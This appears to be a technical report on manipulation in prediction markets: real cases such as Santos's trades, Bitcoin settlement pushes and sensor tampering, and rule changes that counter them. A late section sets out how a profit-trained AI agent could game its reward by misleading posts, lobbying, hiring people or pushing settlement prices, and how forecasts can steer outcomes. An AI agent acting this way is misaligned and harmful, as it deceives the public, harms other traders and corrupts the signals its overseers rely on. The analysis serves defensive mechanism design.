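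DARPA, the US military's research agency, proposed a market on political events that the press called "terrorism futures". According to *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets* (Di, Dimitrov and He, 2019), Congress stopped the project because of worries that terrorists could profit from their own attacks. A sponsor can reduce this incentive by choosing a small b, but honest traders would then earn less for their information too.

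### When the traders decide the result

In some markets, the people with the best information also decide the outcome. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) analyses a small market of this kind. Alice and Bob each receive a private clue of 0 or 1. Alice trades first, in a market that opens at 0.50, and Bob may trade after her. Each then votes 0 or 1, and the contract pays the average of the two votes in dollars. If Bob doesn't trade, he votes honestly according to his clue.

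Suppose the market is an LMSR with b = 100, and Alice buys until the price is 0.80. Bob can now earn about $22.30 in either of two ways. He can buy until the price is almost 1 and vote 1, as Alice will, so that each contract pays $1. Or he can sell until the price is 0.50 and vote 0, so that each contract pays 50 cents. He would have earned more by joining Alice if she had stopped just below 0.80, and more by voting against her if she had gone further.

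| Price after Alice's trade | Bob's gain if he votes with Alice ($) | Bob's gain if he votes against her ($) | Alice's gain after Bob's best vote ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 35.7 | 8.7 | 33.6 |
| 0.80 | 22.3 | 22.3 | 47.0 (if he votes with her) |
| 0.90 | 10.5 | 51.1 | −51.1 |

When Bob is likely to trade, Alice therefore moves the price to 0.80, and Bob cooperates. If she expects Bob's clue to be 0, she moves the price to 0.20 instead, and both vote 0. Together they collect $69.3, the most that the sponsor can lose. They don't need to communicate, because Bob can infer everything he needs from Alice's trade.

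The final price exactly matches the outcome, but only because Alice and Bob made them match. Bob's vote no longer depends on his clue, and Alice's depends on what she expects Bob's clue to be. A sponsor who checked the market's accuracy would find it perfect, but would learn very little about what Alice and Bob honestly thought.

Alice's price is an honest estimate of the result only if Bob is very unlikely to trade. Chakraborty and Das give an example with a market based on the Brier score instead of the logarithmic one. If Alice thinks Bob's clue has a 75% chance of being 1, she chooses the collusive price unless the chance that Bob stays out of the market is above about 95%. Even when her price is honest, she still votes to suit her contracts.

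Votes in this model are free. Di and colleagues studied two employees who choose each week how hard to work on a project while trading on whether it will succeed. If the employees prefer either working hard or loafing for reasons other than trading profit, and the strength of that preference falls within a certain range, they work exactly as hard as they would have without the market and report honestly. If they have no such preference, the market may change how hard they work and lead them to report dishonestly. The proof assumes that each employee expects the other to think only about the current round.

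This result is reassuring for a company whose employees can win a few dollars in a market but could lose their jobs by delaying a project. It is less reassuring about AI agents, which give up almost nothing by posting a message or casting an online vote, so their situation is closer to the one in Chakraborty and Das's model.

### People who bet on themselves

In the clearest human case, former US congressman George Santos traded contracts on whether he would attend the State of the Union address on 24 February 2026. Akin Gump's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading in State of the Union* (2026) summarises the CFTC order that settled the case against him. Santos bought "yes" contracts from 12 to 22 February. Early on the 22nd, he asked his followers on X what suit he should wear to the speech. The price rose sharply within hours, and he sold all his contracts at a profit.

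The next day he posted that his trip had become "a nightmare", and the price fell. Hours later he posted a video insisting he would attend, and the price rose again. About 40 minutes after that, he began to buy "no" contracts. On the day of the speech he posted that he was watching from an airport, and he sold those contracts at a profit too.

His first profit came from an ordinary pump and dump, since he sold his "yes" contracts before anyone knew whether he would attend. His "no" contracts gave him a reason to stay away. *'I bet on myself. Literally'* (Neumeister, 2026) reports that on the eve of the speech, Kalshi's price implied a chance of close to 75% that he would attend. At that price, anyone who controlled the outcome could have bought a "no" contract for about 25 cents and made sure it paid a dollar. The CFTC based its findings on his influence over the event and his misleading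 posts, so they don't depend on whether he missed the speech on purpose.

Santos agreed to give up about $17,500 in profits, pay a penalty of the same size and stop trading on CFTC-registered exchanges for three years. Kalshi, which put his profit at $17,839, also banned him for life and fined him $71,356.

Several candidates for office have bet on their own campaigns. Neumeister reports that Kalshi fined Laurie Buckhout, a congressional candidate in North Carolina, $2,589 for bets of less than $1,000, and banned her for three years. ABC News' *Prediction market Kalshi suspends 3 congressional candidates* (2026) covers further cases. Small bets on one's own victory are unlikely to change an election, because candidates already want to win and the bets add little incentive. If $1,000 bought 2,000 contracts paying $1 each, becoming one percentage point more likely to win would raise a candidate's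 expected payout by $20. A bet on losing would be more troubling, because the candidate would profit from defeat.

Kalshi's rule bans trading by anyone with any influence on the outcome, "no matter the scale and importance of the influence". Read literally, it would stop every voter from trading on an election. Akin Gump notes that US law requires much more than influence before a trade is illegal, such as a manipulative act or the misuse of someone else's secret. Sethi warns in NPR's *Polymarket has investigated 'dozens' of election-related cases* (2026) that election prices themselves could become self-fulfilling if they lead voters to think a candidate is losing momentum.

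Some contracts pay if a particular person says a particular word, which is easy for that person to do. In October 2025 Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended a call with investors by reading out a list of words that people had bet on, including "blockchain" and "staking". He made those bets correct without revealing anything about Coinbase's business. He said afterwards that he had done it spontaneously.

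### Pushing Bitcoin's price just before settlement

A trader who can't change an event may still be able to change the number used to settle bets on it. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) is the largest study of this. On 12 February 2026, Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin's price is at least as high at the end of a five-minute window as at the start. A new window opens every five minutes, day and night. Until August, the contract settled on the price at a single instant, which the data service Chainlink computed from prices on many exchanges.

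Traders can move that price by buying or selling Bitcoin itself. In a typical window, people traded about 105,000 of the contracts, and about $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance, the largest exchange. A manipulator needs to move the price only for the last few seconds, so it doesn't have to match all of that trading. If an agent holds 10,000 contracts and a burst of Bitcoin purchases raises their chance of winning by 33 percentage points, the contracts gain $3,300 in expected value. If the agent bought $1 million of Bitcoin and sold it shortly afterwards at an average price 0.02% lower, it would lose only $200, plus fees.

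Dai and colleagues compared Binance's trading after the launch with a period in 2025 before Polymarket listed any contracts of this type. Net order flow, the gap between aggressive purchases and sales, was about 50% higher in the last ten seconds of each window, relative to the rest of the window. In about 6% of windows, with ten seconds left, the contract's price was still between 40 and 60 cents, so a small move in the underlying asset's price could decide the result. The late increase in those windows was about 3.9 times as large as in the others.

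Bitcoin's late price movements also tended to reverse within ten seconds after settlement, by about a quarter in the near-even windows and about a tenth in the rest. They did not reverse this way before the launch. A price change caused by real news should last, so the reversals suggest that much of the late trading carried no information about Bitcoin.

To study the results of these pushes, they flagged the 10% of windows with the most unusual late trading. In each of these 1,613 windows, net order flow in the last ten seconds was at least 16 times its typical ten-second level earlier in the same window. When the push went against a side that the market had priced at 90 cents or more, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal windows. A forecaster who gave that side a 99% chance each time would have had a Brier score of about 0.34 in the windows with such a push and 0.01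 in the normal ones, even though their only mistake was not anticipating the interference.

These figures show that large late trades changed results, but they are weaker evidence of why people made the trades, because a big enough purchase moves the price whatever its purpose. In the windows where one side was at 90 cents or more, 304 pushes went against that side and 300 went with it. A manipulator would have little reason to push towards a result that was already almost certain, so many of the flagged windows probably contain ordinary trading. The better evidence of manipulation is that the late trading appeared when the contract was introduced, was concentrated where it could decide the result, and then reversed.

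### Who gained, and why hedging is an unlikely explanation

Polymarket's trades are on a public blockchain, so Dai and colleagues could calculate each account's profit. They classified an account as a manipulator if it traded in at least five flagged windows and made at least $2,000 in them overall. Of about 243,000 accounts, 821 met both criteria.

| Type of account | Profit in flagged windows ($ million) | Profit in normal windows ($ million) |
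|---|---|---|
| 821 accounts classified as manipulators | 8.2 | 0.1 |
| 227 market makers | −0.6 | 3.1 |
| All others, mostly retail traders | −7.6 | −3.2 |

The classification is based on profits, not on evidence that these accounts traded Bitcoin on Binance. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that an account could pass the test through luck or unrelated information. Any group chosen because it won in certain windows will show a profit in those windows, and a lucky group would also roughly break even elsewhere. One way to measure the role of luck would be to choose the accounts using half of the flagged windows and calculate their profits in the other half. Without such a test, $8.2 million is better read as an upper estimate of what these accounts gained from manipulation.

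An innocent explanation is that Polymarket's market makers were hedging. A market maker who has sold many "up" contracts loses money if Bitcoin rises, and can offset this risk by buying Bitcoin. Those purchases would also push the price up.

Dai and colleagues reject this explanation for two reasons. First, when a contract is almost certain to win or lose, a small change in Bitcoin's price barely affects its value, so the market maker has almost nothing to hedge. Yet pushes overturned about a third of the near-certain results they opposed. Second, market makers' exposure built up steadily through the 300-second window, but net order flow on Binance was still about zero after 215 seconds, and then roughly $1.7 million arrived in the last ten. The argument is weaker for near-even windows, where market makers have something to hedge and might wait until the end to do it.

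### Effects on Bitcoin's own price

Dai and colleagues also built a model of the two markets. A manipulator buys one contract and later decides whether to buy Bitcoin just before settlement. The purchase pays if

h(A) − h(m) > A − m

where m is Bitcoin's price before the push, A is the higher price the manipulator has to pay, and h is the contract's chance of winning at each price. This is the break-even test with one contract: the gain in the contract's value has to exceed the amount overpaid for Bitcoin.

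In the model, Bitcoin's market makers know that a late purchase might be an attempt to push the price up, so they raise their price less in response. This makes Bitcoin cheaper to trade, but its price reflects less of what informed traders know. The smaller response also hurts ordinary people who bought the contract. If Bitcoin falls early in the window and genuine buyers then arrive, the price recovers less than it should, so the contract wins less often. In one worked example, a buyer pays 50 cents for a contract that wins 47% of the time.

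Hanson and Oprea reached the opposite conclusion, arguing that a manipulator can improve prices by making it more profitable to become informed. In Dai and colleagues' model, by contrast, the share of orders from informed traders is fixed, so manipulation can't attract more of them. The manipulator also takes the place of an informed trader in the last stage. In a five-minute market, traders have little time to do research in response to manipulation, so a fixed share of informed traders seems a reasonable assumption.

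The model also predicts that longer contracts are safer. A push can change the outcome only if the price is close to the line between winning and losing, and the price tends to move away from that line as more people trade. If 30% of orders come from informed traders, the chance that a push could still change the outcome is 50% after one round of trading, 15% after ten and 7% after twenty. Consistent with this, Polymarket's 15-minute Bitcoin contract, which settled in the same way, raised late order flow by only about 7%, with no detectable reversal afterwards.

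### Settling on an average price

In August 2026, a few weeks after the press reported the first version of the study, Polymarket changed the settlement rule. The contract now settles on Bitcoin's average price over 60 seconds instead of its price at one instant, so pushing the price for ten seconds moves the settlement price by only a sixth as much. If the price is heading for $5 below the line, a manipulator now has to raise it by $30 for ten seconds or by $5 for the whole minute, when raising it by $5 for an instant used to be enough.

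| | 12 February to 8 April (single price) | 20 May to 6 August (single price) | 14 August to 31 October (60-second average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in late order flow since before the launch | 50% | 30% | 13% |
| Late increase in near-even windows, relative to others | 3.9 times | 3.3 times | No detectable difference |
| How often a side priced at 90 cents or more lost after a push against it | 34% | 27% | 2.5% |
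| How often such a side lost in normal windows | 1.0% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

For the last two rows, Dai and colleagues measured the contract's price 10 seconds before the end under the old rule and 60 seconds before the end under the new one.

Using the same test as before, they also identified 921 accounts that made money from pushes in the 79 days before the switch. These accounts made $7.4 million in flagged windows before the switch and $8,000 in an equally long period after it.

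That collapse is only partial evidence that the new rule worked, because accounts chosen partly for their luck would earn less in the next period under any rule, and only 323 of the 921 were still trading. The rate of overturned results would also have fallen somewhat without any change in behavior, since a ten-second push now has less effect whatever its motive. The change in order flow is stronger evidence. Trading is no longer heavier in the windows where a last-second push used to decide the result, which is what we would expect if manipulators stopped once the push no longer worked.

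The manipulators don't seem to have found a way around the new rule. Some order flow moved into the earlier part of the final minute, but it wasn't concentrated in near-even windows. After the switch, 6.2% of windows still met the old threshold for flagging, compared with 10.3% before it. If ordinary trading was similar in the two periods, about 60% of the windows flagged before the switch would have met the threshold without manipulation.

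### Thermometers and rulings

A contract that settles on an instrument's reading can give someone a reason to tamper with the instrument. On 15 April 2026, a sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport in Paris recorded an unusual jump in temperature. A Polymarket trader who had bet $119 on a high temperature that day made $21,398, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). The trader must have bought around 21,500 contracts at about half a cent each, with each contract paying $1 if the bet won. Raising the chance of winning by one percentage point would therefore have increased the expected payout by about $215, more than the whole bet.

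No other weather station in the area recorded the jump, and the bet was about 20 times the trader's usual size. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that Météo-France, the national weather service, inspected the station and its data and then filed a complaint of tampering. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, by Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, reports that bets on unexpected temperature spikes won twice that month. These reports were written early in the police investigation, and none of them establishes who tampered with the sensor or how.

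Polymarket switched to a sensor at another Paris airport, but that is also a single instrument, and a manipulator could interfere with it in the same way. Using the median of several stations would help more, because warming one thermometer doesn't affect the others. Chainlink already combined prices from many exchanges, but this did little to protect the Bitcoin contract. When Bitcoin becomes more expensive on one exchange, traders immediately buy it on the others, so pushing up the price on Binance raises it on all of them.

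Traders can also try to influence the people who interpret a contract's rules. Polymarket settles many of its contracts through UMA, a system in which anyone can propose a result. If somebody disputes the result, holders of UMA's digital token vote on it, and they may own contracts whose value depends on the vote. In March 2025, before Ukraine and the United States had signed a minerals deal, the token holders ruled that Ukraine had agreed to one. Press reports blamed a single holder who controlled about a quarter of the votes. A few months later, the token holders ruled that Volodymyr Zelensky had not worn a suit, although several news outlets had described his outfit as one.

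The Ukraine ruling looks more like interference than the suit ruling, where honest people could disagree about what the word "suit" means. But the break-even test applies to both. A token holder with 100,000 contracts gains $1,000 on average if their vote makes a favourable ruling one percentage point more likely. A contract that settles on news reports gives traders a similar reason to press a journalist to change an article. Either kind of interference makes the market's record less useful, because anyone who later measures accuracy will compare the forecasts with a wrong answer.

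### Knowing the outcome without changing it

Insider trading is a different problem, although exchanges often pursue it with the same rules. An insider who bets on information other people don't have moves the price towards the truth, whereas a trader who controls the outcome can make any price accurate by changing the outcome to match. The law firm Katten describes two investigations at Kalshi in which traders allegedly knew the outcome in advance, either because they could control it or because they learned it before the public did.

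US authorities have accused a soldier of using classified information to bet on the removal of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and a Google engineer of using internal data to bet on the company's annual search rankings. Akin Gump explains that such cases depend on a duty to the owner of the information. Santos's plans were his own information, which is presumably why the CFTC charged him with manipulation instead. An employee who learned of his plans and traded on them could have faced an insider-trading charge.

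NPR reports that campaign staff have also made thousands of dollars by using private polls to bet on their own candidates. Kalshi has blocked dozens of them, though at least one found a way around the block. By October 2026, Polymarket had investigated dozens of bets related to the US midterm elections for insider trading or manipulation, and a person familiar with the cases said it had referred at least two to the CFTC.

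The information in such trades can arrive too late to be much use. *Why Did Polymarket Trading Surge an Hour Before the Iran War Started?* (Overton and Pan, 2026) reports a spike in bets on the war about an hour before the US strikes began. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that somebody knew about the strikes in advance. If somebody did, the price became more accurate for about an hour, and the people about to be attacked could have taken it as a warning.

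Insiders also make the market worse for everyone else. Suppose a contract is equally likely to win or lose, and 10 out of 100 traders know which. A market maker can't tell which traders are insiders. When someone buys, the chance that the contract will win rises to 55%, and when someone sells, it falls to 45%. To avoid losing money, the market maker has to sell at 55 cents and buy at 45, so an uninformed trader loses 5 cents on average. If half the uninformed traders leave because of this, the insiders become 10 out of 55, and the gap between the buying and selling prices widens from 10 cents to about 18.

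The effect on the price's accuracy depends on which traders leave. Losing people who trade at random does little direct harm. But someone with an insight worth 3 cents per contract could no longer profit from it, even at the original gap, so the price would stop reflecting that insight. None of the reports on Kalshi and Polymarket measures the size of this effect.

### What an AI agent could do

Nobody appears to have published a confirmed case in which an agent trained on trading profit changed an event, a settlement price or a ruling. The tools that would let it do so are ordinary ones:

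- By posting, it could mislead people about its developer's plans, as Santos did about his own, or campaign for an outcome it had bet on.
- By email, it could ask a journalist for a correction, send evidence to the people who rule on a dispute, or lobby an official. Many of these messages would be legitimate if the agent had no bet on the result.
- With an account on a second exchange, it could push a settlement price.
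- With money to hire people, it could pay someone to attend an event, say a word or stand beside a thermometer.

An agent can pass the test N × d > cost more easily than a person can, because messages are cheap. Suppose an agent holds 10,000 contracts and sends 1,000 emails for a total of $5. It breaks even if the emails raise its chance of winning by 0.05 percentage points. An agent trying to maximise average profit would also have no reason to care about its reputation or the law unless the reward included them.

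An agent trained on recorded markets can't learn these methods by trial and error, since nothing it does will change an event that has already happened. It might still try them later because it has read about them. An agent trained in a simulation could learn them directly if the simulated events respond to its actions.

In live training, whether an agent learns to influence events depends largely on how the developer compares attempts. Suppose eight copies of an agent each hold 100 contracts on the same real event. One copy spends $2 on an action that makes the event ten percentage points more likely. Every copy's contracts gain $10 in expected value, so the copy that acted ends up $1.75 below the group's average, and GRPO would discourage the action. If each copy had its own simulated world, only the one that acted would gain. It would finish $7 above the average, and training would reinforce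 the action. A method that compares an agent's results over time, like Q-learning, could reinforce it on real events too.

Pushing a settlement price seems the easiest of these methods for an agent to discover. It requires only ordinary trades, and the five-minute Bitcoin contract settled 288 times a day, so an agent would have had many chances to try it, with quick feedback each time. The hobbyist agent described earlier, which was trained on similar 15-minute contracts, watched Binance's prices but could not trade there. If a developer let such an agent trade Bitcoin but rewarded it only for its profit on Polymarket, the cost of each push would not reduce its reward. The agent would only have to notice that buying Bitcoin late in the window made its "up" contracts win more often.

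## Changing the market's rules or the agent's reward

A market's sponsor can remove some exploits by changing how the market pays traders, and a developer can remove others by changing what earns the agent a reward. Most of these changes also reduce what honest traders earn for their information, and a few create new exploits.

### Paying less for later trades

Delay and bluffing are profitable because a correct trade pays as much later as it does now. Stanko Dimitrov and Rahul Sami proposed discounting later trades in *Non-myopic strategies in prediction markets* (2008), and their joint paper with Chen and colleagues develops the idea. After each round of trading, the market maker multiplies all further gains and losses by a factor δ between 0 and 1. A trader who raises the price of an event from p to p′ after k rounds therefore gains

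δᵏ × b × ln(p′/p)

if the event happens.

In the earlier coin game, where a contract paid only if two coins both landed heads, Alice pretended to have heads a third of the time when she had tails. Suppose δ is 0.5, so her final trade pays half as much. Her bluff still loses $40.50 at the start, so it is worth making only if Bob then raises the price to about 0.94 instead of 0.75. Bob will go that high only if bluffs are rare, and in equilibrium Alice bluffs one time in 15 when she has tails. The average Brier score of the price after Bob's trade falls from 0.06 to 0.016.

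No value of δ above 0 completely prevents bluffing. If Bob fully trusted Alice, he would push the price almost to 1, and under the logarithmic rule she could then earn an arbitrarily large profit by correcting it, even after the discount. However, Chen and colleagues prove that when two traders have independent clues, the price converges to the value implied by their combined information. The expected remaining error shrinks exponentially with the number of trades.

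The discount also applies to people who learn something late. A forecaster who discovers in the second round that a 50-cent contract is worth 80 cents expects to earn $9.6 instead of $19.3, so nobody will do the research if it costs $15.

Ban (2018), in *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions*, points out that this discount reduces bluffing without preventing it, and proposes a different one. Each forecast's score gets a factor that depends on when the trader made that forecast. Someone who replaces an old forecast with a new one receives

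k(t) × S(new forecast) − k(t′) × S(old forecast)

where S is the score, t and t′ are the times of the new and old forecasts, and k falls over time. Ban proves that a steep enough fall makes prompt honesty an equilibrium when the traders are estimating a number and their errors follow a normal distribution. The exception is when the errors are perfectly correlated.

The discount needed depends on that correlation. Suppose two forecasters are equally precise and share no starting estimate. If their errors have a correlation of −0.9, so that one usually guesses too high when the other guesses too low, k has to fall to a fifth between Alice's two forecasts. If the correlation is −0.5 or higher, k doesn't have to fall. A sponsor will rarely know the correlation, and Ban admits that the advice on choosing a discount is partly speculative.

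Ban's rule also pays people for repeating the current price. Logarithmic scores are never positive, so a smaller factor makes the same forecast's score less negative. With b = 100 and a price of 0.80, an agent that repeats 0.80 after k has halved from 1 to 0.5 expects to earn $25 without knowing anything. Ban considers this a minor flaw because the sponsor's total loss stays within the original limit. But an agent trained on profit would learn to repeat prices, so the rule would stop the bluffing but create a new way to drain the subsidy. Deducting the unearned payment would restore the earlier discount and therefore the bluffing.

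### A market that tries to guarantee honesty

Ban's rule makes honesty the best strategy only if the other traders are honest too. Ghoneim and Williamson (2012), in *Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets*, wanted it to be best whatever the others do. They show that an ordinary market based on a scoring rule needs three conditions for honesty:

- Traders report in an order fixed in advance.
- Each trader reports once and influences the others only through that report.
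- No trader expects to lose money by taking account of what others think.

Their own market is meant to work without these. Each trader reports a private estimate, formed before hearing from anyone else, and a final estimate, which the market displays. After the event, the market compares each trader's final estimate with another trader's private estimate, chosen to make the first trader's expected gain as large as possible, instead of with the previous price. Traders then gain nothing by waiting, because the market already pays them as if they had reported at the best moment. They also gain nothing by misleading others, because that can't affect the others' private estimates.

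For example, suppose an LMSR market with b = 100 opens at 50%, one trader believes the probability is 40%, and another believes it is 70%. In an ordinary market, the trader who believes 40% expects $2.0 from trading before the other and $19.2 from trading after. The new market pays $19.2 in both cases.

The sponsor has to cover these larger payments. Its maximum loss is fixed in an ordinary market but grows here in proportion to the number of traders. If forecasts must lie between 1% and 99%, the sponsor can lose at most $68.3 in the ordinary market, but up to $459.5 per trader in the new one, or about $46,000 with 100 traders. Ghoneim and Williamson argue that no cheaper design could drop the conditions.

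The proof also assumes that each trader has only one account and can't affect the event. An agent that believes the event has an 80% chance of happening could open a second account and use it to report a private estimate of 1%. The market would then compare the agent's main forecast with 1%, and the agent's expected profit would be $318.6 instead of the $19.3 it would earn against an estimate of 50%.

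The payment formula has a more basic problem. Once the outcome is known, the full version of the market pays each trader the larger of two amounts, one for the final estimate and one for the private estimate. A trader who knows nothing can report 99% as one and 1% as the other, and one of them will always be nearly right. Against another trader's estimate of 50%, this guarantees a payment of $68.3, more than three times what an honest trader who believes 80% would expect to earn. The published proof does not cover this strategy because it treats the two amounts separately. A simpler version avoids the problem by paying only for the final estimate, but it requires that traders expect to benefit from listening to each other.

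### Auctions that remove the value of speed

A frequent batch auction is the usual proposal for ending races to trade on news. The exchange collects orders over a short interval, such as a second, and executes them all at one price. Aldridge explains that if there are too few contracts for everyone, traders share them in proportion to their orders, so arriving a microsecond earlier gives no advantage.

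Suppose market makers are offering 1,000 contracts at 55 cents when news makes each contract worth $1. In continuous trading, the fastest of ten agents buys them all and gains $450. In a batch auction, the ten agents have to outbid each other. If they bid the price up to 99 cents, they share a gain of only $10, and the market makers receive the other $440.

*How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) cites research by Aquilina and colleagues on the cost of trading races in the shares of Britain's 100 largest listed companies. Races accounted for about 20% of trading volume and cost other traders about 0.005% of the value traded. These figures don't show how well batch auctions would solve the problem. Exchanges also have a reason not to adopt batch auctions, because they make money by selling faster connections. Still, several European exchanges run periodic auctions alongside continuous trading,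 while the US exchange IEX delays all incoming orders by 350 microseconds.

Batching could also make prices less informative, as what happened after Taiwan abandoned it suggests. Under batching, as in a Kyle market, a large buyer raises the price of all their own contracts.

If the sponsor of an LMSR charged everyone in a batch the closing price, it would save money on public news but learn less from people with private information. Agents competing to trade on an announcement would push the price from 0.50 to 0.99 and share $4.6 instead of $68.3. But a lone forecaster who believed the probability was 0.80 would do best by stopping at about 0.66, for an expected profit of $9.3 instead of $19.3.

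### Fees and liquidity-sensitive prices

A fee can make wash trading unprofitable, but it works less well against the race to trade on announcements. In an LMSR market with b = 100, a price of 0.50 and a fee of 2 cents, a forecaster who believes 0.80 stops at 0.78 and expects to earn $16.6 instead of $19.3. The first trader to read an announcement stops at 0.98 and earns $59.5 instead of $68.3. The fee cuts the forecaster's expected profit by 14% and the fast reader's profit by 13%, so it doesn't favour information over speed. It also leaves price errors smaller than 2 points uncorrected.

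Liquidity-sensitive pricing tackles a different problem, which is that an LMSR sponsor has to choose b before knowing how many people will trade. The sponsor can instead let b grow with the number of contracts sold:

b = α × (q₁ + q₂)

The market maker starts as if it had already sold some of each contract. With α = 0.05 and a starting count of 100 for each outcome, b begins at 10, and the sponsor can lose at most 10 ln 2, or about $6.93. Once the count reaches 1,000 for each outcome, b is 100 and trades move the price as little as in the earlier examples, but the sponsor can still lose at most $6.93. Traders pay for this extra liquidity, because the two prices now add up to more than 1. When the counts are equal, buying one of each contract costs about $1.07, although the pair will pay exactly $1.

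This limits how much of the sponsor's money a fast or uninformed agent can take. It also pays the least to whoever trades first, when prices reflect the least information. The forecaster who raises the opening price to about 0.80 would now expect to make less than $2. A round trip is still free, as in the LMSR, so the sponsor would also need a fee to prevent wash trading. These figures follow from the formulas and assume that traders behave as the theory predicts.

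### Position limits and the US listing standard

A position limit caps the number of contracts a trader can hold, which is N in the earlier test of whether influencing an event is profitable (N × d > cost). With a limit of 500 contracts, no plan that costs over $500 can be profitable. The trader who won $21,398 on the temperature at Charles de Gaulle Airport would have collected no more than $500. Cheap actions can still be profitable. With 500 contracts, a message that costs one cent only has to raise the chance of winning by more than 0.002 percentage points. For the limit to work, the exchange also has to recognise when one person or agent controls several accounts.

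With a limit of about 85 contracts in the LMSR market, a trader who made an event ten percentage points more likely would gain $8.5 instead of $13.9. But the limit would also stop an honest trader who believed the probability was 0.80 from moving the price above 0.70.

With three or more outcomes, the damage can be harder to undo. Fortnow and Sami prove that when traders have limited money, no smooth scoring rule always leads them to move the prices straight towards their beliefs. Traders with different beliefs may even make the same trade, so an observer who knows their budgets still can't work out what they think. A position limit restricts the number of contracts instead of the possible loss, but would presumably cause similar problems.

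Under the US Commodity Exchange Act, an exchange may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation", and CFTC staff reaffirmed in 2026 that this rule covers event contracts. Dai and colleagues argue that short-term contracts on asset prices raise the concern behind this rule. The Act's phrase sets no numerical threshold, but an exchange could apply it by comparing the most a trader could gain from changing a result with the cost of changing it.

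Pushing Bitcoin's price costs less overnight and at weekends, because less Bitcoin trades then and the same amount of money moves the price further. Of the windows in which Dai and colleagues flagged a push, 56% fell overnight and 44% at weekends, compared with 40% and 27% of normal windows. An exchange could therefore suspend its shortest contracts or lower its position limits when trading is thin. Settling on an average price has the best evidence of any rule change discussed here, since most signs of manipulation disappeared after Polymarket adopted it.

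A strict listing rule would also exclude questions that markets are especially useful for answering, since Chakraborty and Das observe that traders sometimes have better information because they can affect the outcome.

### Scoring the forecast instead of the trade

A developer who only wants forecasts can avoid most of these exploits by asking the agent for a probability and rewarding it with a proper scoring rule. If the agent can't trade, and nobody sees its forecast before the event settles, it can't move prices, deceive readers, collude with rivals or collect subsidies. If it makes only one forecast per question, it also gains nothing by waiting or bluffing.

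Replacing LMSR profit with the logarithmic score loses little of the training signal, because both favour the same answer unless a trading agent can do something other than make one honest trade.

The rest of the training procedure must not undo the benefit of a proper score. Besides leaving out the division by the standard deviation, Turtel and colleagues dropped the common penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour, which would have required the model to balance accuracy against similarity to the original. They also scored an unreadable answer at −8 under the logarithmic rule, where the worst valid forecast scores about −6.9, so the model could not improve its score by failing to answer a hard question.

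### Forecasts that change their own outcome

People ask for forecasts to act on them, and their actions can change the event being forecast. The theory of proper scoring rules normally assumes that this doesn't happen. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces the assumption to a 1956 paper by McCarthy, which required that neither the forecaster nor the person asking could influence the event.

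Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, examine what happens without that assumption. They call a forecast performative if it affects the outcome, and treat it as honest if it matches the probability that results from publishing it. In their example, a newspaper's AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. If the system states the probability p, the chance of a run becomes

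f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all honest, because making any one of them gives the event that probability. The table gives the expected Brier score for these and two other forecasts.

| Stated chance of a run | Actual chance after publication | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
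| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The system scores best by announcing that a run on the bank is certain. This overstates the danger and helps to cause the run, even though the system can't trade and has no money at the bank. Forecasts of predictable events get better Brier scores, and what happens to a bank is easier to predict when its customers panic than when they are calm.

For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that some proper scoring rules bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honesty as the designer likes. These rules are impractical because they make accuracy enormously more valuable at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can do this. In about 950 simulated cases with five outcomes, the average straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was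 0.10. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation, but only for two outcomes and particular forms of influence.

If the scoring rule can't make a forecaster honest, the training method can still help. Oesterheld and colleagues show that a forecaster becomes honest if each update treats the chance of the event as fixed and only moves the forecast towards that chance. Training on past events does this automatically. GRPO should come close on live events if every attempt in a group faces the same outcome, as the eight copies did in the earlier example.

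A system trained this way can still cause a bank run. With the formula above, it would settle at 10% if its forecasts started below 60%, and at 90% if they started above. Both forecasts are honest, and nothing in the training favours the one that lets the bank survive.

An agent can also affect the outcome by influencing a decision-maker. For example, a company might ask how likely each of two projects is to succeed, then carry out only one. If the true chances are 60% and 5%, the agent's expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.24 if the company chooses the better project and about 0.05 if it chooses the worse one. The agent therefore gains by making the worse project look more attractive. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson removes this incentive by making forecasters compete in a zero-sum game. If two forecasters with the same information each receive their own score minus the other's,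 honest forecasts earn them zero whichever project the company picks, so neither benefits from an easier question.

### Rewards that don't favour harm

An agent that can do more than forecast can change the event by means other than its forecast. In *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) ask how to pay forecasters so that they never gain by making things worse for the sponsor.

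Suppose a project has a 40% chance of success, and an agent pays a penalty of $100 multiplied by its Brier score. If it forecasts honestly, it expects to lose $24. If it sabotages the project and then forecasts 0%, it loses nothing. The sponsor can fix this by adding a bonus of $100 if the project succeeds. When the chance of success is q, an honest forecaster's expected reward becomes

100q − 100q(1 − q) = 100q²

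This is $16 at a 40% chance of success and $0 after sabotage. It always rises with the chance of success, so the agent no longer has a reason to cause failure.

Shi and colleagues describe what they call an overpayment result. With n agents, any mechanism that never rewards harmful actions must, in the worst case, cost about n times as much as one that sometimes rewards them. The intuition is that if ten agents could each sabotage a project, each needs its own bonus.

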